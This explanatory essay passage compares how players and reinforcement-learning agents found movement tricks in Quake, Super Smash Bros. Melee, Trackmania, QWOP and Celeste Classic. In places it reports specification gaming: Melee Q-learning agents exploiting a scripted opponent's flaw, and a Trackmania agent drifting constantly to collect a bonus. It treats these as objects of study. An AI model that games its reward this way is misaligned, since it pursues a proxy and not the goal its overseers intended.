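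While Carmack was complaining about strafe jumping, his colleagues were making use of it, and Quake III shipped with levels that had room for difficult jumps. The best known jump is on The Camping Grounds, where a player can strafe jump from a bridge to the map's only railgun, a powerful weapon. The jump takes a little under 3 seconds, while the ordinary route takes 10 to 15. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin think the jump was clearly intended and call learning it a rite of passage.

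Players also built DeFrag, a modification of Quake III that replaces the fighting with races through obstacle courses designed for strafe jumps and rocket jumps. Some players use it to practise for ordinary matches, and others choreograph group stunts and set the recordings to music.

By 2010 id had fully accepted strafe jumping, and Quake Live, a version of Quake III that ran in a web browser, had official tutorials on it. The game later added an automatic hop that let beginners bounce in a straight line by holding forward and jump. Rock Paper Shotgun notes that this is faster than running but slower than real strafe jumping, so the technique was still worth learning. Valve, whose Counter-Strike games descend from Quake and inherited its physics, has instead tried to stop players from bunny hopping.

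We know much more about what the designers intended here than we do for Tribes. Our account of skiing depends largely on Youngblood's memory, but Carmack wrote before release that he didn't want strafe jumping in the game. By that standard, a strafe jumper was gaming the specification. But people at id wanted different things, and a level designer had planned for players to jump to the railgun in the finished game.

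### Agents trained for speed

*Quake 1 Movement Physics Reinforcement Learning* describes Matthew Earl's project to teach a computer to strafe jump. Earl copied the first Quake's movement physics in Python and trained an agent on it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that keeps each change to the policy small. Training took 150 million steps, or about a day on a desktop processor. The agent then beat the then-current human record on 100m, a map that speedrunners use for practice.

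Earl ran the trained policy in the real game, so the result didn't depend on errors in the Python copy. A modified Quake server paused at the end of each frame until the agent had sent its next movement command. This setup recorded times about 0.15 seconds ahead of those in a human player's recording. Earl found the offset by comparing the small drop at the start of the map, which every player falls through at the same rate, and corrected the agent's time before comparing it with the record.

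The agent acted only through movement commands, in a training world with no weapons or opponents. Earl's summary omits the individual keys and the reward formula but gives a final score of about 5,700. That looks like a distance, since a good run on this map takes about ten seconds, and a player averaging 570 units per second would cover 5,700 units in that time. If so, the agent was rewarded for getting down the course quickly, with no bonus for jumping or for choosing the right angle.

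The main training statistic covers only attempts with a "zero start", which suggests that Earl started other attempts with the player already moving. This probably helped the agent too, because it could practise landing at high speed before learning to reach that speed by itself.

So Earl steered the agent towards the trick mostly by choosing the task. The map was open, only speed mattered, and Earl knew from human players that the physics allowed speeds above the limit. The agent found the same exploit and used it better than they did. This is good evidence that trial and error can discover strafe jumping, even with the narrow range of angles in the first Quake, but much weaker evidence that an agent would find it while learning to do something else.

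Earl hoped to see strafe jumping, so the agent also wasn't exploiting a flaw in Earl's specification, although Carmack may have considered the technique a bug.

The more recent *BunnyRL* (2026) encouraged its agent more directly to bunny hop. It trained the agent, also with PPO, on a course of platforms that a player can't complete by walking, because the last gap is too wide to cross without built-up speed. The simulated physics imitate those of Valve's Half-Life 2 engine, Source, which still contains bits of Quake code.

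The reward centred on forward progress and sustained speed. In later training runs, the developers added rewards for skipping unnecessary platforms and penalties for stalling and for suicide. They wanted fast runs rather than "safe but slow hopping patterns", which sounds like what the agent had been doing. Rewarding sustained speed points the agent strongly towards bunny hopping, since that is the only way to go fast. The project's page doesn't list the agent's controls, but air-strafing requires at least controls for jumping, moving sideways and turning.

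Even with these hints, the agent needed 1.6 billion steps to finish the course for the first time and 3.1 billion to finish it consistently. At 100 steps per second of game time, the first finish came after the equivalent of 187 days of continuous play, which took 13 minutes on the developers' computer.

BunnyRL's first finish therefore took more than ten times as many steps as all of Earl's training. That doesn't mean the trick was harder to learn, because Earl's map was an open run and BunnyRL's agent had to land on platforms. *BunnyRL* doesn't compare the agent with expert players, though visitors can race the agent's best run in a playable demo that uses the same simulator. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to use the extra speed for a purpose, in this case to cross a gap.

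### Agents trained to win

Both of these agents trained on tasks whose goal was to move fast, so neither had to discover that speed was useful. A better test of whether agents pick up players' tricks unprompted would be an agent trained only to win at Quake. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes such agents, which DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III. The modified game looked less violent but kept all the core mechanics.

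Thirty agents learned by playing about 450,000 five-minute games with and against one another. They saw only the pixels on the screen and had no recordings of human play. Their rewards came from game events such as picking up a flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent, and none was tied to speed or jumping. The weight of each event in an agent's reward changed during training, and the changes that led to more wins spread through the population.

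The agents still had some incentive to be fast. They made 15 decisions per second and discounted future rewards by 1 percent per decision, so a flag reached one second sooner was worth about 16 percent more to an agent. A faster agent could also fit more captures into five minutes.

These agents had the controls that players use to strafe jump, but much less precise control than a human has. At each decision they chose whether to jump, whether to press left or right, whether to press forward or back, and how fast to turn. Together with looking up or down and firing, these choices made 540 possible combinations. The agents could turn at only two speeds in each direction, and the game repeated every choice for four frames.

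The simplest version of strafe jumping needs no turning. A player who runs straight ahead, jumps and then holds forward and right speeds up from 320 to 392 units per second in 0.3 seconds, enough time for the agents to make four or five decisions. Continuing to gain speed takes some steering, but a wide range of angles works in Quake III, so coarse turns would often be good enough. To jump again on landing, an agent would only have to release the jump button for one decision in mid-air and then press it again. If DeepMind left the movement code unchanged, the agents could almost certainly exceed the speed limit, though less efficiently than a good player.

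Players could not rocket jump in these games because each carried only one gadget, equivalent to the railgun, which makes no explosion to propel a jump. Quake III's scripted bots have a setting for how readily they use weapons to jump. In the settings that Jaderberg and colleagues list for their evaluation bots, it rises from 0.1 at the lowest skill level to 1.0 at the highest, and there is no setting for strafe jumping.

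It is harder to say whether the agents did strafe jump. Neither the 2018 paper nor *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's later account of the work, reports it. Both describe human-like tactics, such as following a teammate or waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The researchers identified these by cutting games into two-second pieces and sorting the pieces automatically, using 56 yes-or-no facts about each moment, such as where the flags were, which room the agent was in and who was visible. None of these facts concerned speed or jumping, so the analysis would probably have missed strafe jumping even if every agent had been doing it.

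Still, the agents most likely used strafe jumping little, if at all. It is the most famous trick in the game, and the researchers watched plenty of footage, so they would probably have mentioned it if the agents had used it regularly.

The maps may be one reason. Half of the experiments took place in flat mazes of rooms and corridors, where a player has to turn often, and the other half on rugged ground with rocks and cacti in the way. DeepMind also generated new maps throughout training, so an agent couldn't perfect one fast route as a speedrunner would. An agent's first clumsy attempts at strafe jumping might also send it into a wall, and the only benefit would be getting a flag slightly earlier.

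The agents didn't need strafe jumping to beat their human opponents, either. In a tournament with 40 experienced players of first-person games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents reacted faster and hit their targets more often, but they still won more than humans did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Nothing in the paper suggests the human players used strafe jumping. The agents might have had more reason to find extra speed if their opponents could outrun them.

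DeepMind later trained agents on the full game of Quake III, with its other weapons and the maps professionals play. Jaderberg and colleagues report that these agents were starting to challenge the researchers in test matches. The full game would have been a better test because strafe jumping helps most on tournament maps, but the account doesn't describe how the agents moved.

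## Wavedashing in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game Nintendo released for the GameCube in 2001. Players score by knocking each other out of bounds, and a fighter who has taken more damage flies further when hit. Its most famous movement trick is wavedashing, a short slide along the ground. The game's director, Masahiro Sakurai, removed wavedashing from the sequel, and many competitive players stayed with Melee.

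Melee is also useful for comparing players with agents, because some agents have learned it by trial and error alone and others from recordings of human games.

### How a wavedash works

A fighter in mid-air can dodge when the player presses a shoulder trigger. In Melee, the player can aim this air dodge with the control stick, and the fighter moves a short distance in that direction. To wavedash, a player jumps and immediately air dodges diagonally down into the ground. The ground stops the fall, but the fighter keeps sliding sideways.

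An air dodge leaves a fighter helpless until landing. SmashWiki's *Wavedash* explains that the fighter then can't act for another 10 frames, or a sixth of a second. After that the game treats the fighter as standing, though it is still sliding. The guide *Advanced Movement Techniques* adds the frames before take-off, for a total delay of about 13 frames for most characters and 18 for Bowser, who is slow to jump.

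A dash starts sooner than a wavedash but restricts what the player can do next. As Bishop explains in *Chronicling the evolution of movement in Super Smash Bros*, a dashing fighter can't use certain attacks, grabs or shields, while a wavedashing fighter can use anything available from a standing position. A wavedashing fighter can also slide backwards while facing the opponent, so a player can slip out of reach of an attack and strike back before the attacker recovers.

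Wavedash distance differs by character because each character has its own friction with the ground. Luigi slides furthest, and Peach and Zelda slide least. If friction reduces a fighter's speed by a constant amount f each frame, a fighter who starts sliding at speed u travels about u²/(2f), so halving the friction doubles the distance.

The angle matters too. If a fighter dodges at speed v and at an angle θ below the horizontal, and only the sideways part of the motion survives the landing, then u = v cos θ. A 45-degree dodge slides half as far as a nearly flat one. (SmashWiki has all of the dodge's momentum going into the slide, but then the angle wouldn't matter, and it also reports that flatter dodges go further.)

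Luigi dashes slowly, so wavedashing is the better way for him to travel. Other characters use it more for positioning. James "Swedish Delight" Liu, a Melee professional, told Bishop that it isn't crucial for every character or player.

### What Sakurai said about it

The earliest known description of wavedashing is a post about "mad dashing" by the user Ultimate Melee on 24 January 2002. For years players instead credited Toadbanjoconker, who reportedly found the trick that spring while trying to catch an item during an air dodge. If the second discovery was independent, the trick was fairly easy to find by accident.

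According to SmashWiki, most players thought wavedashing had little practical use until a tournament player called Ken showed how much faster and safer it made an attack. Within a year it was the professionals' preferred technique, though a few, such as Aniki, refused to use it. Players also argued for years about whether it was a glitch or an intended feature.

In *Way of the Sakurai*, an interview in the May 2008 issue of *Nintendo Power*, Hoffman and Thomason (2008) asked Sakurai whether wavedashing was intentional or a glitch. He replied, "Of course, we noticed that you could do that during the development period." He then turned to the sequel without explaining why the trick had stayed in *Melee*.

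Later accounts add details that aren't in the interview. SmashWiki cites the interview for the claim that Sakurai left wavedashing in because he didn't expect it to affect play much. Inverse's *The most controversial Smash Bros. mechanic ever just turned 20* (2021) reports that he decided not to remove it. The developers knew about the trick and released the game with it, perhaps because they liked it, ran out of time or thought it didn't matter.

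Sakurai may have hinted at wavedashing on the Melee website, where he wrote that it was "worth looking into some creative uses" of the aimed air dodge. According to Source Gaming (2015), a site that translates his writings, he most likely meant ways of getting back to the stage, which is the more natural reading.

*Stop Bugging Me* (Infil and blackadde, 2017), an essay on bugs in fighting games, argues that the developers didn't foresee players using the slide as a form of movement. That could still be partly true, since they could have noticed the slide during development without expecting tournament play to depend on it. But because the developers knew about the slide, wavedashing is a poor example of specification gaming. If Youngblood's account is right, skiing is a poor example for much the same reason.

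### Removal from the sequel

Super Smash Bros. Brawl came out in 2008 for Nintendo's Wii. Sakurai told Hoffman and Thomason that he wanted it to appeal to players of all levels. He saw a growing gap between beginners and advanced players, and thought removing wavedashing would help close it. He added that this wasn't a big priority and that he also wanted Brawl to feel different from Melee.

Players could no longer aim an air dodge in Brawl, so they couldn't drive a fighter diagonally into the ground. Carmack's fix for strafe jumping had spoiled ordinary running. Sakurai had less reason to worry about side effects because he was already changing the speed and feel of the whole game.

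Competitive players disagreed over whether Brawl could work as a tournament game without wavedashing. It did get tournaments, but Bishop (2018) reports that its competitive scene never matched Melee's and eventually faded away. In 2018, 17 years after its release, Melee's professional scene was stronger than ever. Nintendo had removed wavedashing only from the new game, so players who disliked the change could keep playing Melee.

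It is less clear how much of this was about wavedashing. Brawl was also slower than Melee, and fighters had a 1 percent chance of tripping whenever they dashed. Sakurai also removed L-cancelling, in which players press the shield button just before landing to recover faster from an aerial attack. In *Sakurai answers some (old) questions* (2015), translated by Source Gaming, he again blamed the gap between beginners and experts, along with the difficulty of L-cancelling on a Wii Remote. He admitted to some reluctance, because the technique felt good to pull off. Siliconera reports in *Super Smash Bros. Director On Finding The Balance Between Fun And Complexity* that when Edge magazine later asked why tournament players preferred Melee, he attributed its popularity to its speed.

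Better evidence about wavedashing itself comes from people who did play Brawl and tried to restore the trick. In a forum thread called *hybrid air dodge had thread is closed for ever*, players discuss 90 lines of code by a programmer known as Phantom Wings that restored Melee's air dodge. The code included a timer to stop players from stacking one wavedash on another. Even in this thread, players took both sides of the debate.

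Other studios deliberately added wavedashing to their games. Infil and blackadde praise Rivals of Aether, whose developers made the input easier, taught it in the tutorial and gave every character a useful wavedash. Nintendo brought back a slower version in Super Smash Bros. Ultimate in 2018.

### Agents trained without human games

The first agents to beat strong human players at Melee, described in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017), learned without any human data. They gained 1 point for each knockout and a little for damage dealt, and lost the same amounts when they were knocked out or damaged. Most of the agents played as Captain Falcon on a single stage.

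Agents trained with two learning methods played very differently against the game's own scripted opponent. Actor-critic agents, which adjust their policy directly, attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action, consistently learned to stand near the edge of the stage and let the opponent land the first hit of a two-hit attack. The second hit missed, and the opponent went over the edge and died. This exploited a flaw in the environment, but the flaw was in the opponent's script, not in the physics.

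Firoiu and colleagues then trained an actor-critic agent in self-play against old versions of itself. After two weeks, they took it to two major tournaments, where it played ten ranked professionals and finished ahead of each, with a total of 65 kills to 36 deaths. But one player found that crouching at the edge of the stage kept the agent from attacking and eventually made it fall off the other side.

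Firoiu and colleagues don't mention wavedashing, so we don't know whether their agent used it. The agent could probably perform it. At each decision it combined one of nine stick positions with one of five buttons or no button, which makes 54 actions. The researchers don't list the buttons, but they mention shielding as a basic tactic, so one button was probably a shoulder trigger. If the stick positions were the centre and eight directions, two of the 54 actions were dodges aimed diagonally downwards. An agent acting at random just after take-off would then wavedash about once in 27 tries.

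The agents made 30 decisions per second, typically in 50 or more copies of the game at once, so they must have wavedashed by accident many times. Learning to do it on purpose is harder, because the slide brings no reward until the agent follows it with a well-chosen attack or retreat. *Stop Bugging Me* recounts how one of its writers learned to wavedash as a beginner in 2002, did it just because it was possible, and lost to people who couldn't wavedash but hit hard. An agent early in training would have much the same trouble.

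Captain Falcon also gives an agent less reason to persist with wavedashing, since 19 of the other 25 characters slide further. Firoiu and colleagues found that Peach took 26 hours to break even against a fixed set of trained opponents, compared with 53 for Captain Falcon. They think this is probably because agents learn to use quick, powerful attacks more easily than fast movement.

Firoiu's description of the agent's style leaves the question open. In an email to TechCrunch that MIT CSAIL quotes, he wrote that the agent used "a combination of human techniques and some odd ones too", and that both benefited from its faster-than-human reflexes. The agent reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people.

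*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), a follow-up, removed that advantage by delaying every action. The new agents also trained in self-play, with a neural network that predicted what the game would look like when each action took effect. Against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK, they won three games out of eight with a delay of 12 frames and two out of seven with 14. This paper doesn't mention wavedashing either, though the delay wouldn't rule it out, because an agent can time the dodge from its own jump without waiting to see the fighter leave the ground.

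### Agents trained on replays

Firoiu's next project used imitation learning, in which an agent learned to reproduce play from recorded human games, followed by self-play. In *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, written under the username vladfi1, he credits the recordings with making the new agent "play a lot more like a human" than the original. That suggests the self-taught agents had missed some human habits, but he doesn't name any.

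A set of agents called MIMIC is direct evidence that agents can learn wavedashing from players. Each agent learned one character by copying recorded games, with no reward for winning. The model card, Hugging Face's *Upload MIMIC character checkpoints + model card*, reports that they wavedash. It lists a figure of about 16 percent for Captain Falcon when the agent plays a copy of itself, but does not specify what this is a percentage of.

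MIMIC's predecessor, HAL, also learned from human games but could not wavedash because its outputs, which covered attacking, jumping, grabbing and doing nothing, didn't include the trigger press that starts an air dodge. MIMIC's developers added that option, but their agents still didn't wavedash because a bug in the code that passed on the button presses silently dropped this one. The agents began to wavedash only after the developers fixed the bug in April 2026. Before then, anyone watching them play could easily have concluded that they hadn't learned the trick.

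The strongest recent agents combine both kinds of training. Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained Faynt to imitate about 840,000 ranked human games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The better of its two models won 240 of 244 games against 14 earlier releases when both sides played the same character, although those opponents acted with a delay and Faynt didn't.

Faynt almost certainly learned wavedashing from the recordings, because they come from ranked players, wavedashing is routine in high-level play, and Faynt's controls include the trigger. But Janati and colleagues' analysis of how Faynt's play changed during training covers damage, early leads and lost lives, not movement techniques.

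Even if the finished agent wavedashes, that wouldn't prove that the trick helps it win. During reinforcement learning, Faynt paid a penalty for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. For a simple yes-or-no choice that the imitation policy makes with probability q and the new policy with probability p, the penalty is

λ [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where λ sets its strength. Suppose the imitation policy wavedashes 20 percent of the time in some situation, and the agent would do better to cut this to 2 percent. The expression in brackets is then about 0.153. In the first round of reinforcement learning λ was 0.1, so the penalty was about 0.015. Dealing one percentage point of damage earned 0.01, so the change would have to be worth more than 1.5 points of damage each time the situation came up. A mildly harmful human habit could survive that.

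Janati and colleagues then put the better model through a second round with much looser settings. They cut λ to 0.003, added an equally weak penalty on the difference measured in the opposite direction, and tripled the weight on reward. In the same example, the change would now have to be worth only about 0.05 points of damage. Wavedashing that survived this round would be much more likely to be useful. The model weights are public, so other researchers could run the finished agent and count its wavedashes.

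## Trackmania, QWOP and Celeste: players and agents on the same course

The effect of a single movement trick on whether an agent wins is hard to judge from a Melee match. It is easier to judge in a race, where players and agents are both scored by time. Programmers have trained agents on two games that players race, Trackmania and QWOP, and researchers have tried automated search on a third, Celeste Classic.

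Trackmania is a series of racing games by the studio Nadeo. Each driver races alone against the clock, and thousands of people may compete for the record on a single track. The best-known agents play Trackmania Nations Forever (2008), which is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same run. The forum post *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable* explains that the game's replay files contain only inputs. A replay of a new trick therefore contains everything needed to reproduce it.

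### How sliding makes a car faster

In Trackmania, a driver can speedslide by holding the car at a slight angle to its direction of travel, which makes it accelerate faster than it would in a straight line, whereas sliding slows a real car down. According to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of attempts to build Trackmania agents, a speedslide can't save any time below a speed of 400 and is hard to benefit from just above it.

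Players use the neo-slide on slow, twisting tracks. JetPunk's quiz *Trackmania tricks* defines it as a drift at a speed under 200. The driver steers fully into the corner, lets go for a split second, then steers again while holding the brake. Done well, this preserves the car's momentum around the corner. Players don't find it difficult once someone has explained it.

Some other tricks look more like plain bugs. In a bugslide the car drifts at 90 degrees, and in an uberbug it bugslides into a wall and gains speed from the collision. It is less clear whether Nadeo planned speedslides or neo-slides.

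### The shortcut on A02

A02 is a track of about 15 seconds, with a left turn, a big jump and a right turn into the finish. Its history shows how slowly thousands of players can search even a very short course. The dates and times below come from Coconote's *A02 Race History & Shortcut Discoveries* (2024), which is machine-made notes on a video. The order of events is probably right, but some details may be wrong, and one player seems to appear as both Rollin and Roland.

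In 2010 the record was 15.61 seconds. Players already wanted to skip the first turn, and William B thought of using a bugslide to flip the car backwards over the wall. This route first took 16 seconds, and in 2012 he got it down to 15.80, still slower than the ordinary route. Meanwhile another player, Race Hans, found that speedsliding before the jump was faster than driving straight, and lowered the record to 15.57. By 2018 better landings had brought the record down to 15.44.

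In 2021 a new tool let players build runs frame by frame. They used it to get William B's shortcut down to 15.42, then used other new techniques to reach 15.17. Hardly anyone could reproduce these runs by hand. In 2022 a player called Jav found that a car taking the jump at a pixel-perfect angle could pass between the trees. Jav's tool-assisted run was slightly slower than the 15.17 run, at 15.19, but people could drive this route by hand, and they soon lowered the record to 15.28.

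So the idea of a shortcut on A02 was about as old as the serious competition there, but for 14 years players missed a version they could perform. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip* recounts how players similarly theorised about a skip on D07 for over a decade before anyone managed it. On D06, by contrast, they seem not to have looked. Thirteen years after the game's release, Rollin found a shortcut there that Sledziewski, in *Gamers Needed 13 Years to Find This Obvious Shortcut in Trackmania*, calls pretty obvious once you know about it.

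### What Linesight's agent found

The strongest public results on a range of tracks come from Linesight, a project that trains agents on Nations Forever. Its agent beat ten of twelve prestigious world records in the official campaign. Linesight classes these runs as tool-assisted, so they can't go on the official leaderboards.

The agent receives a small greyscale image of the screen. Its reward is the distance it covers along a reference line through the track over the next seven seconds. The game's physics runs at 100 steps per second, but Rulka's *Configuration Guide*, which documents software derived from Linesight's, gives a default of 20 actions per second. At that rate, the seven seconds cover 140 actions, and rewards within them are not discounted.

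The seven-second limit affects which tricks the agent has a reason to use. Suppose a car loses d metres while setting up a slide and then comes out of it faster by Δv. It makes up the lost distance after d/Δv seconds. If the car loses 3 metres and gains 0.6 metres per second, that takes 5 seconds, so the agent has a reason to slide. If the car gains only 0.4 metres per second, it takes 7.5 seconds, and the slide appears to lose distance overall, even on a track long enough to recover it.

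An earlier test used Hockolicious, a popular player-made map that takes about a minute and requires many low-speed manoeuvres. Linesight trained for 80 hours with the game running at nine times normal speed, equivalent to 30 days of driving. The agent's time of 54.06 seconds would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts. Human players didn't reach that time until the map was six years old.

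It is less clear what the agent did on A02. In *AI*, a blog post about Linesight's video, Marshall writes that the agent found a faster route and beat a six-year-old record. He also repeats a claim that it took hours to find shortcuts that players had needed up to 20 years to find. But Nations Forever is less than 20 years old, and a six-year-old record doesn't fit the players' history, which shows the record falling several times in 2022.

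One possible explanation is that Linesight compared its agent with the best run on the ordinary route. Hall of Dreams describes the project at the start of 2024 and doesn't mention the ten records, so the A02 run probably came later. In 2024 the 15.44 from 2018 would have been six years old. But Jav's shortcut between the trees had been public since 2022, and the developers could have drawn the agent's reference line through it. Because the agent's reward follows that line, it would then only have had to learn to drive the shortcut. With a line along the road, it would have had to discover the shortcut itself. Without knowing which line Linesight used, we can't count A02 as an independent discovery.

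### Teaching an agent the neo-slide

The best evidence about a trick that an agent didn't learn by itself comes from Yosh, a YouTuber who spent three years trying to train a Trackmania agent that could beat him. He had 17 years of experience with the game by then. After letting the agent use the brake, he added a reward to encourage it to drift.

At first the agent earned a reward for any drift. PC Gamer's *One man's years-long quest to train an 'unbeatable' Trackmania AI* reports that it found a way to drift constantly, which earned plenty of reward but kept its top speed low. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* describes it snaking back and forth down the straights. Yosh then rewarded drifting only above a minimum speed. The constant drifting was specification gaming, as in CoastRunners, and Yosh had caused it by trying to teach the agent a real racing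 technique.

Hall of Dreams explains why Yosh needed a bonus. During hundreds of hours of driving, the agent had almost certainly performed neo-slides by accident. But a bad neo-slide is slower than none, so the agent had no reason to repeat it and never got good enough to save time with it. Yosh therefore gave a high reward for neo-slides whether they helped or not, and removed it once the agent had mastered them. The agent kept sliding everywhere for a while, then gradually stopped wherever a slide didn't save time.

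The ordinary reward was enough for the agent to keep using the neo-slide, though the agent hadn't discovered it with that reward alone. It probably didn't keep the useful slides out of habit, since it dropped the useless ones. But this was a hobby project, not a controlled experiment, and the agent might eventually have found the trick in a longer run without the bonus.

A different agent might also not have needed the help. On the simplest of Yosh's three maps, his agent's best time was 29.00 seconds. The professional commentator Wirtual, with over 10,000 hours of experience, took more than ten hours to beat it with 28.98. The next day Linesight announced a time about half a second faster than either. Hall of Dreams mentions no bonus for sliding in Linesight's reward, and according to the title of the project's Hockolicious video, the agent learned to drift. If the drifting includes neo-slides,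 Linesight's agent learned them without the help that Yosh's agent needed.

Players quickly found shortcuts on all three of Yosh's maps, which had no checkpoints between start and finish. His agent had found none of these shortcuts, though it had trained on the maps for far longer than the players had spent looking. If its reward depended on progress along the road, as in most Trackmania projects, it had little reason to leave the road.

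### When bonuses backfire

Rewarding agents for known tricks doesn't always help. Rulka's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* compared two agents on A01, the first track in Nations Forever. One trained without a bonus, and the other earned a small bonus for speedslides and neo-slides throughout training. After four hours, the agent without the bonus had a best time of 24.53 seconds, compared with 24.94 for the other. The agent with the bonus also trained for more than twice as long before it first finished the track.

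Rulka then added the bonuses to an agent that could already drive A01 in 24.52 seconds. Bonuses of the same small size left its best time unchanged. With bonuses ten times as large, the agent didn't finish any evaluation races in almost four hours. Perhaps it had learned to get more reward by sliding than by finishing, although Rulka doesn't describe what it did on the track.

A permanent slide bonus rewards the agent every time it slides, so it can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based reward shaping. Yosh avoided this by removing the bonus, which returned the agent to its original objective after it had learned to slide.

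One of Rulka's own runs added slide bonuses partway through training, on a schedule somewhat like Yosh's. In Rulka's *Experiment*, it reached 24.15 seconds after almost 18 hours, while an agent with Linesight's settings and no bonus reached 24.51 seconds in about 10 hours. After the same number of training steps, the agent with the bonuses was still faster, at 24.28 seconds to 24.51. But the agents also differed in their networks, exploration and several other settings, so the bonuses may not explain the faster time.

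Hall of Dreams suggests changing the training tracks instead. The human record on A01 requires two speedslides at speeds where they barely help, so an agent trained only on A01 would have great trouble discovering them. An agent could learn to speedslide on faster tracks first and then move to A01. Earl may have helped the Quake agent in a similar way, by starting some attempts with the player already moving.

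### Yosh's record on A01

Yosh came back to Trackmania in 2025 with an agent for A01. The human record, 23.79 seconds by a player called Eddie, had stood for two years. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* says the agent earned reward for finishing faster. The agent matched the developers' target time after more than 3,000 attempts. After 400 hours it was consistently within hundredths of a second of Eddie's record, and it eventually finished in 23.75 seconds.

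That was only 0.04 seconds better, or less than 0.2 percent. The agent chose an input 20 times per second, which was not often enough to hold the ideal angle in a drift, so Yosh added a helper that found the angle automatically. With the helper, the agent reached 23.72 seconds and beat the human record about half the time.

The agent had probably learned to speedslide before it got the helper, since A01's record relies on speedslides and it is hard to see how the agent could have beaten it without them. Dexerto doesn't say whether Yosh had again used a temporary bonus to teach speedsliding, so this isn't firm evidence that an agent found the trick unaided.

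Yosh then trained the agent on separate sections of the track and added brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of small variations on a run's inputs. The search found a slightly misaligned seam in the road. A car that hits it the right way pops up just enough to start the downhill jump early and carry more speed. Yosh used the seam to cut the time to 23.64, which players had struggled to match in tool-assisted runs.

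The seam is a flaw in the environment, where somebody placed a piece of road slightly wrong. The agent hadn't learned to use it after hundreds of hours of reinforcement learning. Training favours actions that work reliably, but the bump helps only at one exact position and angle, and usually does nothing or spoils the run. Brute-force search needs only one success, because replaying the same inputs in a deterministic game gives the same result.

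The players hadn't reached their limit either. In August 2025 Rollin drove A01 in 23.78, a hundredth of a second faster than Eddie.

### QWOP

QWOP is a browser game by Bennett Foddy about a sprinter on a 100-metre track. The player controls the sprinter's thighs with the Q and W keys and the calves with O and P. Most beginners fall over at once. Many of those who get moving end up dragging one knee along the ground, which is slow but stable.

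In 2021 the programmer Wesley Liao trained an agent on QWOP, and it settled on the same gait. Gizmodo's *An AI Was Taught to Play the World’s Hardest Video Game* calls this "knee-scraping" and reports that it got the runner to the finish, though nowhere near record speed. Liao recorded some games with longer strides for the agent to learn from, which helped slightly, but the agent still couldn't master the best players' technique of swinging the legs up and forward to gain momentum.

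Kurodo, one of the top QWOP players, then gave Liao 50 videos. According to Gizmodo Australia, the agent trained for 25 hours alone, 15 hours on Kurodo's data and another 25 hours alone. It learned the leg swing, but Techrecipe's *AI wins the 100m running game this time* gives its time as 1 minute 8 seconds, about 20 seconds slower than the human record.

So the technique alone didn't make the agent fast. Liao's reward had also discouraged a low torso, vertical movement and bent knees, to teach the agent a proper stride. Liao next pre-trained a new agent briefly on the old one, then rewarded only forward speed. Gizmodo's *40 Hours of Training Was All an AI Needed* reports that after 40 hours the new agent ran the course in 47.34 seconds, a second faster than the human record.

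The posture rules helped the agent while it was learning to run but probably held it back afterwards, much like Yosh's neo-slide bonus. Liao didn't publish a run in which a new agent trained for as long on speed alone, without demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Kurodo's demonstrations.

A later project, qwop-gym, rewarded speed without any rules about posture. At each step the reward was

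R = C_s (Δs/Δt) − (C_t/C_f) Δt,

where Δs is the distance covered since the last step, Δt is the time taken, C_f is the number of frames per step, and C_s and C_t set the weights on speed and time. By default, finishing earned an extra 50 and falling cost 10.

qwop-gym's best agent finished in 5.3 seconds on the game's own clock, which would have placed it fifth in the world. The human record was by then 4.6 seconds, or 45.53 seconds in real time, so players had also overtaken Liao's agent. qwop-gym also trained agents by imitation, and its project page doesn't say whether the best one learned from recordings, so it's unclear whether the result shows that an agent can move beyond knee-scraping without expert help.

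### The spike jump in Celeste Classic

Celeste Classic is a 2015 platform game by Maddy Thorson and Noel Berry, made for PICO-8, a small game engine with deliberately retro limits. Speedrunners have submitted more than 750 verified runs of it. One of their basic techniques is the spike jump, which works because spikes kill the character only when it is moving towards them. The player dashes up through the spikes from below and touches the floor beneath them, which restores the dash. The player can then jump and dash across the rest of the pit.

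In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find the spike jump. They modified a practice version of the game to restart instantly at a spike pit, then fed it random button presses and scored each attempt. The program rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs, without learning from one attempt to the next.

PICO-8 has six buttons, which makes 64 combinations. Even though the program changed its inputs only on every fifth frame, a 60-frame attempt has 12 choices and 64¹², or nearly 5 × 10²¹, possible sequences. For random search to succeed so quickly, a large share of those must produce a spike jump. Cook and colleagues also made the search easier by starting every attempt right at the pit, so the program didn't have to cross a level first or discover that spikes were worth investigating.

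They distinguish rediscovering a known glitch from hunting for new ones. To make a program look for another way across the pit, they would have to exclude the spike jump, which is hard because a player can perform it with many timings and irrelevant extra inputs. They suggest asking the program for a faster crossing, or building situations that nobody knows how to beat.

Cook and colleagues also built a system that steps through a game one frame at a time and looks for unfamiliar states. They ran it on three other PICO-8 games but report no new glitches, and they didn't train a learning agent on any game. The paper is therefore evidence that search can find an easy trick, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned policy would.

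Cook and colleagues' discussion of controls does bear on learned agents. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames per second, but a well-known competition for Mario agents accepted only 25 decisions per second, too few for tricks that depend on a single frame. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame rate in the graphics menu during a run, but Cook and colleagues know of no agent that has had access to a game's settings. Agents in the Pac-Man competitions couldn't reach the game's famous broken final screen either, because they played a researcher's copy that didn't have it.

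### Who found each technique first

Players found nearly all of these techniques before any agent did, but they had much more time. They had been racing in Nations Forever for nine years when the first known Trackmania agent appeared in 2017, and that agent flipped its car off the track. A fairer test is whether agents found the same techniques without help.

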